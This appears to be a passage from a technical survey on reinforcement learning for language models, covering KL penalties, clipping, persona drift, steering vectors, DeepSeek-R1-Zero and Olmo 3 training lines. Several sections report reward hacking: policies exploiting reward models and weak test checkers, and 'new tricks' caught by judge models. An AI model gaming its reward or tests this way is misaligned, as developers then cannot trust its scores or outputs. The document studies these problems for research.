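Early RLHF took the distance from the initial model more seriously than a small fixed β does. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each step to reach it:

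$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right).$$

If the target KL is 10 and the policy's KL is 15, the relative error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2, and β rises by 2%. β doubles after 35 such steps. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended up about equally far from the initial model. A fixed β sets only the penalty per unit of KL, so a policy will still move far from the initial model if the reward for doing so is high enough.

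Few developers still use the controller. Lambert notes that open-instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI, now uses a fixed β of 0.05. Ivison and colleagues built their recipe on that library and set β to zero.

### Long reasoning has to move away

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty and explains why in only a few sentences. Its developers consider the restriction unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from the initial model's distribution.

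Dropping the KL penalty makes sense if the goal is accuracy. The base model started near 0% on AIME and had to learn to write solutions of up to 20,480 tokens, which it had rarely produced. Penalizing distance from the base model would partly penalize the behavior that training is supposed to create. If two policies solve the same problems, a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one closer to the base model.

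How much a KL penalty restricts training depends on its coefficient β and on how the policy changes. In the exact solution for a single prompt, a base model that is right once in a thousand attempts needs a divergence of only 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) to be right every time. The penalty for this change is 0.007 at β = 0.001 and 0.28 at β = 0.04, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. But real training also changes many tokens that don't affect the answer. If the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token over a response of 10,000 tokens, it totals 500 nats. The penalty is then 0.5 at β = 0.001 and 20 at β = 0.04. With a fixed reference, the penalty at β = 0.04 would rule out such a policy.

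DAPO's argument for removing the KL penalty is therefore a good one when the penalty is strong and the reference model is fixed. It is weaker when the penalty is small and the reference model is updated during training, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero still learned to reason at length with that kind of penalty.

The case for removing the KL penalty also depends on the starting model. Removing it does little harm with a base model, which has no assistant persona to lose. The case is weaker for a chat model, which has a persona and may need to change less during training because it already solves more of the problems.

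A model that needs to move far in reasoning doesn't necessarily need to move far in voice. A single KL total covers both the reasoning, which users may never read, and the final answer, which they do. In Reflection's RL run on mathematics, code and agent tasks, the reasoning became slightly less predictable and the final answers became much more predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the average negative log-probability of the tokens that the model sampled. It rose from 0.63 to 0.69 nats for reasoning tokens and fell from 0.25 to 0.06 for final answers, where the typical probability of a token went from about 78% to about 94%.

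This measures diversity, not persona, and the mix of tasks changed five times during the run, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that a developer could treat the two parts separately. DAPO's argument is compatible with a penalty that applies only to final answers, or only to ordinary conversation.

DAPO also loosened the clip, the main restraint left once the KL penalty is gone, because plain GRPO had made the responses to some prompts nearly identical. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip applies, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, since loosening that as well could push the probability of some tokens to zero. Sampled responses became more varied, but a response that starts at a probability of 0.001 could now exceed 0.5 after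 26 rounds of sampling instead of 35. A rare voice is therefore more likely to survive, and also more likely to become dominant if it accompanies correct answers.

### A reward that stays accurate

Liu and colleagues instead argue that the reason for the KL penalty in RLHF doesn't apply when a rule compares the final answer with the known solution, because the rule stays just as accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy requires. They add that removing it may improve performance, citing Hu and colleagues, whose Open-Reasoner-Zero is another attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero from Qwen2.5 base models.

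This argument about protecting the reward works well for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. It is weaker for agents, whose checkers are programs that inspect files or run tests. Before repairing their data, Ivison and colleagues had a language model examine the checkers for their terminal tasks. The model judged 76.4% of the checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

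Reflection's developers also had to deal with cheating. They used a judge model to look for it in software and terminal solutions that had passed their tests, and updated the judge's instructions as the policy discovered new tricks. They also trained a separate model for conversation with a learned reward model, a situation in which Liu and colleagues would expect a KL penalty to help. In the first version of that recipe, conversational quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the remedies as stronger judges, better responses to compare against, penalties for specific tricks and new human ratings every two weeks. These remedies improve the reward but don't limit how far the policy can move from the starting model.

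Liu and colleagues can safely drop the KL penalty because their rule-based reward is accurate, but that reward measures only whether the answer is correct. Correct answers in different voices earn the same reward, so an accurate reward does not protect the persona.

### Agents, collapse and reward

Developers are also dropping the KL penalty from recent recipes for training agents, which call tools over many turns. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it so the model would improve faster during RL, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

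Lambert, who is also a co-author of *TMAX*, reports that a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. According to Ivison and colleagues, runs often collapsed after 300 steps. They made training more stable by sampling more responses per prompt, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision and improving the isolated environments in which the agent runs its commands. More reliable environments alone could be enough for a run to train smoothly up to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

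This is the closest these recipes come to a controlled test of β, but it covers only reward and stability, and the developers had other ways to get stability. They did not test how the penalty affected the persona, even though their starting models already had a persona. They applied RL directly to the released Qwen models because SFT on existing data made Qwen 3.5 worse. The exception was the older Qwen 3 8B, which needed SFT first.

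Ivison and colleagues' results show that training on command-line tasks can also improve a model's performance on quite different tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on AIME problems with a terminal available, though it had trained on neither. If command-line training changes how a model approaches math, it could also change how the model talks, but the reported tests don't include conversation. How the researchers chose the final model could add to any such change. They evaluated each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, so they would have picked a checkpoint with a worse manner if it solved more tasks.

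### Limits relative to the sampling policy

Lambert argues that regularization is coming back with tool use, but for a different purpose. The new methods limit how far the model in training may differ from the copy that generated its samples.

The two copies differ for several reasons. Developers usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences between the programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. In large runs the copies also have different weights. Reflection's agents took a median of about 12 minutes per attempt, but around 2% of attempts lasted more than an hour. To avoid waiting for the slowest, the developers kept training while attempts were still in progress, so the tokens in a batch were generated by weights that were on average five updates old. Errors also build up over long interactions. Lambert says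 instability in the TMax runs increased beyond ten assistant turns and was absent below five.

Ivison and colleagues used Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the sampling and training copies of the model. Ordinary clipping is based on the ratio of the two probabilities. DPPO instead estimates the total variation distance, treating the choice as one between the sampled token and everything else, so the distance is the difference between the token's two probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.001 in the sampling copy and 0.003 in the training copy, the ratio is 3, far outside the usual limits, but the difference is only 0.002. If another token falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio of 0.83 is within the limits, but the difference is 0.15, so DPPO treats this as the larger disagreement. The GLM-5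 and Kimi recipes use related rules, which also drop the gradient for tokens that violate them.

Reflection tried to remove the causes of disagreement between the sampling and training copies of its model, Beam. It sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 99%, and restricted the training copy to the same set. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so Reflection also recorded which subnetworks processed each token during sampling and used the same ones in training. The median divergence between the copies was 0.00022 nats per token.

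None of this ties a model to its original persona, because the sampling copy is updated along with the training copy. Suppose a model opens its answers as an assistant 90% of the time, and each update lowers that share by 0.2 percentage points. After 300 updates, the share is 30%, but a sampling copy that lags by five updates is at most one percentage point behind. When the share passes 50%, the divergence between the two copies is 0.0002 nats, close to the median that Reflection reported for its tokens. After all 300 updates, the divergence from the original model is 1.03 nats. A developer who monitored only the divergence between the two copies would see a stable run throughout.

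### What decides the persona when nothing pulls it back

If no term in the objective refers to the original model, a trait can still survive because training has no reason to change it. Reflection's developers measured how this works while training their conversational model. Let *p* be the share of responses that show some behavior, *L* its log-odds, and *g* its advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the approximation

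$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p),$$

where κη is a constant for the speed of learning in a given recipe. A behavior with a positive *g* spreads, one with a negative *g* dies out, and one with *g* near zero stays at the level it had before RL. Change is fastest when the behavior appears in half the responses.

The developers fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. The developers also used the approximation to predict which bad habits would grow under a given reward, and changed the reward to suppress unnecessary formatting and template-like answers. They tested their predictions of reward gains on many more cases than their predictions of particular behaviors. Judges also supplied much of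 the reward, so the equation may fit reasoning RL less well.

It does show what dropping the penalty changes. In the earlier example, the model is right 50% of the time in an assistant voice and 70% of the time in bare working, so the assistant voice has a *g* of about −0.4. *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 if the voice starts at 90%, as with the chat model, and 0.16 if it starts at 20%, as with the base model. At first, the voice therefore loses log-odds almost twice as fast from the base start. With a KL penalty and the chat model as the reference, the voice's share would settle at about 87%. In this equation, which has no penalty, the share keeps falling for as long as the voice is less accurate than bare working. If training makes the two equally accurate, *g* goes to zero and the share stops changing.

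Behaviors rewarded in some tasks can also spread to others where nobody wants them. Some of Reflection's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and afterwards it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The developers solved this by adding penalties for needless follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering. Changing the reward in this way requires someone to notice the problem first.

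### Identity as a training task in Beam

Reflection applied the same approach to the assistant persona as a whole. Its guidelines for Beam list the model's identity as an AI assistant, along with safety, among the principles that no instruction may override. The developers wrote RL tasks in which users ask about the model's identity, either out of curiosity or to try to change it, and a judge scored the answers. In the equation above, *g* is therefore positive for the intended persona on prompts about identity, whereas under a reward for mathematics the value of *g* on those prompts would be a matter of chance.

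RL can reinforce only what the model already does, so the developers first introduced the identity through SFT. They used handwritten and synthetic examples, half with Beam's own system prompt and half with a generic one. These made up 0.48% of the examples in that stage and about 0.01% of the tokens.

They also kept this training apart from most of the reasoning RL. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks and another on conversation, safety and identity. They then combined the two by using them as teachers for a third model, the student. The student writes a response, one of the teachers computes probabilities for each token, and training reduces KL(student ‖ teacher). The teacher is always the reasoning model for mathematics and code, and always the conversational model for questions about identity.

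The report's account of RL does not mention a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but does not rule one out. It describes using KL divergence to monitor the gap between the sampling and training copies of the model, and as the loss in this last stage. This loss comes closer to protecting a persona than an ordinary KL penalty in reasoning RL does, because it measures distance on questions about identity, which a run on mathematics would not cover, and measures it from a model that developers have trained to have the persona they want.

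It is hard to judge how well this works for identity, because the comparison of the student with its teachers covers coding, mathematics, tool use, long documents, instruction following and factual knowledge, but not identity. Refusal rates provide some indirect evidence. During RL, the conversational teacher's rate of correctly handling harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. In the merging stage, the rate for harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the rate for harmless ones rose by 9.9%, so the student did not inherit the teacher's caution unchanged.

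The developers also tested whether the student behaves like a different teacher depending on the prompt. They placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational requests, and the student still reasoned well. But while building these tests, they found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the conversational teacher. So a persona that developers train separately may be present in the final model but not appear when a request looks like a reasoning problem.

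## What persona a base model has before and after R1-Zero-style training

A base model trained without the KL penalty loses no assistant persona only if it had none to begin with, and base models differ in whether they have one. Some answer a bare question much as a chat model would, and studies of activations have found traces of a helpful character in models never trained as assistants.

### Answering without a template

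Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 mathematics problems in three formats: the problem by itself, the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, and a chat template for Qwen's mathematics models. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered the problem, whether well or badly, or only continued the text.

Given only the problem, without a template, the Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model for R1-Zero, answered least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

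The Qwen2.5-Math models were also most accurate without a template. These are their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the problem | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The problem alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question to its answer and trained on the result as continuous text. If so, the models had already been through something close to SFT. Liu and colleagues therefore advise caution in using them to reproduce R1-Zero.

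Many zero-RL runs start from Qwen2.5, including those of DAPO and Liu and colleagues. A run from this family probably starts closer to a chat model than R1-Zero did, although the template experiments covered models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and DAPO used one with 32 billion. It is unclear how much closer its persona is, because the judge checked only whether a response was an answer, and a model can answer every problem without a consistent tone or self-description.

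The prompt also affects how much of a model's change should be attributed to RL. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in each of the three formats, and with suitable training problems all the runs reached about 40%. The run with R1-Zero's template improved most because it started lowest, so much of its training went into restoring an ability that the template had disrupted. Similarly, if a zero-RL model sounds more like an assistant than its base model did in one template, the base model may already have sounded that way in another template.

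Even DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a good deal of assistant text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers acknowledge that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They discuss this as a source of knowledge, but the same pages would also have exposed it to the way an AI assistant writes.

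### The Assistant Axis in base models

A base model's output depends heavily on the prompt, so some researchers look for personas in its activations instead. Lu and colleagues asked whether their Assistant Axis, an activation direction that runs from role-play towards ordinary assistant responses, exists before a model is trained as an assistant.

They first derived the axis from chat models. Each model answered the same questions, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work, in each of the 275 roles from the judged role-play. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the average activations for each role. In all three chat models, the largest component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's default assistant lay very near the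 evaluator end. The Assistant Axis points in nearly the same direction as this component.

Lu and colleagues ran role-play responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The components were nearly identical to the chat model's. The base model's activations therefore already distinguish these characters when it processes the text. Because the chat model wrote that text, this result alone doesn't show that the base model would produce such characters itself.

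In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested how steering changed the text that base models produced. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models' activations during generation. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the openings "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" to complete. They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them by the purpose or traits they described.

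Steering towards the assistant made the completions about jobs describe more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and far fewer spiritual or religious ones. The completions about traits included more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". The other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

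Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in later training. If so, a base model can write as a helpful professional before it consistently identifies itself as an AI assistant. Zero RL could strengthen that professional persona without adding the later associations, and the resulting model might solve problems patiently but describe itself as a person.

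The experiment shows that a base model can express this character when researchers push its activations in the right direction. It isn't evidence that rewarding correct mathematics pushes them the same way. The axis also came from the chat models, so the experiment tested whether the base models respond to a distinction researchers already knew mattered after training.

### When trait directions form

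*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) avoided that problem by extracting its directions from the base model. The researchers studied Olmo 3 7B, for which the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from throughout training, and repeated the main tests on another open model, Apertus 8B.

They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. For each, they gave the model a description of a character, Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, followed by the beginning of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. The model continued the text, and a judge model kept the continuations that were coherent and expressed the intended character. They subtracted the average activation for Alex with the opposite trait from the average for Alex with the trait, and called the difference a persona vector. They then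 added this vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts and scored how strongly the trait appeared, from 0 to 100.

Usable vectors first appeared after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, at about 13 billion tokens. This is an upper limit on the pretraining needed, because the method fails on any checkpoint that cannot yet write coherent text. The vector for evil was close to full strength almost as soon as the researchers could extract it, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

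At the end of pretraining, steering had moderate effects on average, but they varied greatly between responses. Without steering, the base model's evil score was below 2. The standard vector raised the score by 11.2 points on prompts like those used to extract the vector, by 21.5 on dialogues and by 6.7 on stories. In a comparison with control vectors, the largest effect was 42.5 points, for sycophancy. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect on any trait, so the results depend on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

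Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied vectors from the pretraining checkpoints to Olmo 3's chat models. The vectors still worked after SFT, DPO and a final stage of RLVR, and later vectors generally worked better. Even the earliest ones had some effect, although their cosine similarity to the final base-model vectors was only about 0.3 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, unrelated ones about 0). Results were less consistent for Apertus, where evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

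SFT made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness but increased the effects of the other three vectors. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce only at the DPO stage, and the RLVR stage that followed made them only slightly harder still. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe this suppression as concentrated at DPO. They measured how far steering at a given strength raises a trait, which can change even if the model shows the trait unprompted just as often.

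*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, found a different pattern at DPO in the same chat model, with safety-related values increasing during SFT and decreasing during DPO. The two results can both be true, since a model may become harder to push into malice while giving less weight to safety in its ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues also predicted the changes in values from the DPO dataset alone, without training a model, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. This suggests that the content of the preference pairs accounts for much of the change.

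In both studies, the large changes happened during SFT and DPO, which zero RL skips. The change during RLVR was small, but the model had already been through both stages, and reasoning RL may change a base model more. The comparisons did not include the zero-RL models that Olmo 3's developers trained from the same base.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil vector from dialogues and from short stories. All three vectors made the base model's text more malicious, but their pairwise cosine similarities were below 0.5, and each brought out a somewhat different kind of evil. Because many directions can produce a recognizable trait, steering successfully with one does not show that the model stores the persona in that form, or that RL would change it along that direction.

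### The role in R1-Zero's prompt

The conversation template for R1-Zero's training problems required the Assistant to put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and putting the reasoning inside its tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers limited their requirements to this structure so they could observe how the model developed without steering the content of its responses.

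The prompt gives the Assistant a role but very little character. It doesn't mention a company, a tone, a reason to refuse or even that the Assistant is a machine. It describes the Assistant as thinking "in the mind", which fits a human helper equally well. The base model has to fill in everything else from its pretraining.

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems in R1-Zero's template and searched its responses for self-reflection, counting a response only when both a keyword search and a language model detected it. The base model already reflected on its work fairly often. The published examples also differ in voice. In one, a first-person writer exclaims "Aha!" on finding an identity. In another, the writer interrupts the solution for an "awkward silence" and then admits to overthinking. A third uses the "we" of a textbook and proposes checking the conditions again. Three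 chosen examples can't show how common each voice is, but they show that the template alone doesn't fix one persona.

R1-Zero's developers saw reflection grow during RL. The ten reflective words they counted, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one example, an intermediate version interrupts its algebra with an "aha moment", written in what the developers call an anthropomorphic tone.

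Although "wait" became more frequent only late in training, it is more likely that training amplified an existing behavior than created a new one, because the base model already used the word. Reflection's equation for how behaviors spread in RL predicts this delay. With a constant advantage in reward, the log-odds of a behavior change about 25 times faster when it appears in half the responses than when it appears in one in a hundred. Longer responses may also account for part of the rise. R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, which gave the model more room to reconsider its answers.

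Longer responses after training don't necessarily mean that the model has a more reflective character. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO encourages long wrong answers by averaging the loss over each response's tokens. When they removed this averaging and the scaling by standard deviation in a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, incorrect responses became much shorter. They also found more self-reflection in R1-Zero's responses than in its base model's, but responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

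### Mixed languages and unreadable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained mostly on text in those two languages. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct does not penalize this mixing.

Starting from a base model probably doesn't fully explain language mixing, since it also developed in a model that had already been fine-tuned. The developers ran RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had trained on the same kind of conversational reasoning as R1. The model used language consistently at first, but without a separate reward for consistency, it gradually became less consistent during training. With a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, consistency stayed stable. Mathematics scores were about the same either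 way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

Readability shows a similar pattern. R1's first RL stage started from a fine-tuned model and included the language reward, but the resulting checkpoint's output was still sometimes chaotic. When the developers collected training examples from it, they had to filter out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks. Optimizing for correct answers can therefore produce illegible reasoning whether training starts from a base model or a fine-tuned one. The developers do not give rates that would show whether starting from a base model makes the problem worse.

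After its reasoning, R1-Zero gave only the final result, so its answers had almost no voice. To give R1 a style that suited users, the developers first sampled responses from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more, using their versions as examples. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model, translated reasoning into the language of the question and wrote out full solutions. One training example opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". The DeepSeek-R1 paper says that such vivid patterns reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

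### R1's intermediate checkpoints

DeepSeek published scores for three checkpoints between the base model and R1, which show when the conversational ability appeared. IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as formatting requirements. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's response with another model's, so both measure a judge's preferences.

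| Model | Training on DeepSeek-V3-Base | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reasoning RL only | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | SFT on thousands of conversational solutions | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reasoning RL with a language reward | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
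| R1 | Dev3, then RL on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on both IFEval and AlpacaEval. The reasoning RL that followed raised AIME by 15 points, but it raised IFEval by 0.3 and AlpacaEval by 5.7, and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. On these measures, reasoning RL left the starting model's conversational ability mostly unchanged.

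The scores exaggerate the difference in persona between R1-Zero and the other models. The judge in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard saw only the final summary, so that long reasoning wouldn't influence it. R1-Zero's summaries gave little beyond a result, so it would have scored badly even if its reasoning had been warm and considerate. DeepSeek-V3-Base also has no scores on these three tests, so R1-Zero's 46.6 on IFEval could be a large improvement over the base model or none.

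The developers made Dev3 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh, so R1 does not inherit the weights of R1-Zero or Dev2. They used about 600,000 reasoning examples sampled after the first RL stage and about 200,000 other examples. Any drift in R1-Zero or Dev2 could reach R1 only through text that had survived filtering and rewriting. The other examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and what the developers call self-cognition, and they included parts of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. R1's self-description therefore comes at least partly from an existing chat model's training set.

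The last RL stage improved the chat scores most, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. It ran for 1,700 steps, and the final 400 included general requests scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers stopped there because longer training against the preference reward led to reward hacking. Unlike R1-Zero's training, this stage started from a model with a trained persona and rewarded conversational responses that reward models scored highly.

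### Selecting a character or building a habit

In training R1-Zero, RL may have selected a persona that the base model could already produce, with the template and the reward picking out the careful problem-solver from among the writers in the pretraining data. Or RL may have built a problem-solving routine that has very little persona and uses whatever words are useful.

Base models already show reflection before RL, which supports the view that RL selects among existing behaviors. The exact solution for a KL-penalized policy also supports this view, since training reweights responses the starting model can already produce. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, RL improved the base model Llama 3.2 3B only slightly. It worked much better after further pretraining on mathematics, including questions joined with their answers, so RL depended on having suitable behavior to strengthen. The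 "we" that R1-Zero tends to use is also common in mathematical prose and appears in some of DeepSeek-V3-Base's examples.

The idea of a habit with little persona fits other facts better. R1-Zero switched languages within a response, avoided the first person or used "we", and gave answers without addressing anyone. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero's performance as limited in writing and open-domain questions, which were outside its training. A stable character should show in how a model writes a letter or responds to someone who is upset, and R1-Zero was not rewarded for either.

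Comparing R1-Zero with the correct responses of its own base model would help distinguish the two accounts. At the start of training, the model was right in 15.6% of its attempts at AIME problems, so researchers could collect these responses in R1-Zero's template and record their pronouns, languages and tone. If RL only selects by correctness, R1-Zero should have about the same mixture. If one existing voice has almost completely taken over, training has collapsed onto it. If R1-Zero writes in a way that is rare among the base model's correct responses, that would be evidence that training built something new. The same comparison on everyday requests would show whether the result holds outside mathematics.

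On the evidence so far, selection is the better explanation of R1-Zero's reasoning, because the most striking habits already existed in the base model. There is much less evidence that R1-Zero has a persona in the wider sense. Its chat scores are low, as we would expect from a model without a developed manner towards users, but also from one whose visible answers are a single number.

Neither steering experiments nor the DeepSeek runs can isolate the effect of the starting model. Steering experiments show that base models have usable directions for helpfulness or malice, but they involve no reasoning RL. The DeepSeek runs do, but besides starting from a fine-tuned model, Dev2 had a language reward and probably less RL than R1-Zero, since all of R1's training took 41,000 GPU hours and R1-Zero's took 101,000. If Dev2 kept its conversational manner, the reason may be the fine-tuned start, the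 shorter training or both. Separating them would require training the base model and the fine-tuned model with the same problems, rewards and number of steps, and running the same persona tests on each before and after.

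## Released Olmo 3 models that share one base

The Olmo 3 models come closer to a natural experiment on the starting model than the DeepSeek checkpoints do, because three lines of Olmo 3 models start from the same base. The Think and Instruct lines each go through SFT, DPO and then RL, while the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to RL.

If most of the persona forms before RL, the large changes in Think and Instruct should happen during SFT and DPO, and RL-Zero should still behave much like the base model. Four studies help test this. Each uses a proxy for the persona: the variety of a model's responses, how reassuring its advice is, how it chooses between gambles, or how well it recognizes AI-written text.

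### How the three lines differ

All four studies used the 7-billion-parameter models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the base in three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and code, and 50 billion tokens to let it handle longer texts. The developers included instructions and reasoning traces in the second stage to prepare the model for later training. The base is therefore not a pure continuation model, and RL-Zero may inherit some of an assistant's manner from it.

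Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the data for each line:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million examples with reasoning, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | About 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources | About 260,000 pairs, some from conversations with several turns | The same RL stage as Think |
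| RL-Zero | None | None | Separate runs on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix, about 105,000 prompts each |

Karouzos and colleagues report that the RL stage of Think and Instruct uses a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and that RL-Zero has no KL penalty either. In the earlier table of starting models and penalties, Think and Instruct belong in the upper right cell and RL-Zero in the lower right.

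Ettinger and colleagues report that the RL data for Think includes, besides mathematics, general chat and prompts whose answers a program cannot check. Rewards for chat can directly affect a model's manner, so if the persona still changes little during RL, that is stronger evidence of its stability than a mathematics-only run would give.

The Instruct models share some of Think's training. Their SFT started from Think's post-SFT weights, so they had already trained on millions of reasoning traces. The RL-Zero runs differ in length as well as reward, because the developers trained two later versions, labeled 3.1, for more steps on mathematics and code.

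### Large changes at SFT

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks: the base, three checkpoints each from Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. They sampled 16 responses to every prompt, removed any reasoning before the final answer, and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Their main measure of diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers:

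$$D=\frac{1}{120}\sum_{a<b}\big(1-\cos(v_a,v_b)\big).$$

Here *vₐ* is the vector for answer *a*, and the sum covers all 120 pairs of the 16 answers. *D* is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. It averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

The table gives the change at each stage, calculated from their results. PRISM is a set of questions about values and contested topics. In WildBench, a judge model grades answers to difficult requests from real users, and a score of zero corresponds to 5 out of 10.

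| Measure | Base | Think: SFT, DPO, RL | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL | RL-Zero: RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, average of 15 tasks (% of base) | 100 | −62, −4, +4 | −38, −23, −5 | −7 on average |
| Diversity on PRISM (% of base) | 100 | −75, −3, 0 | −65, −11, −1 | −10 to −2 |
| WildBench score | −2.0 | +6.3, +0.8, −0.5 | +6.5, +0.7, +0.9 | 0 to +1.8 |
| IFEval (% of instructions followed) | 44.7 | +33.3, −3.1, +3.8 | +34.0, 0, +3.4 | +1.7 to +15.0 |

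SFT produced the largest change in every row for both lines. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of diversity to its SFT data, since two related teacher models wrote all the examples. Instruct's SFT, a second round after Think's, recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed, probably because its examples came from more sources.

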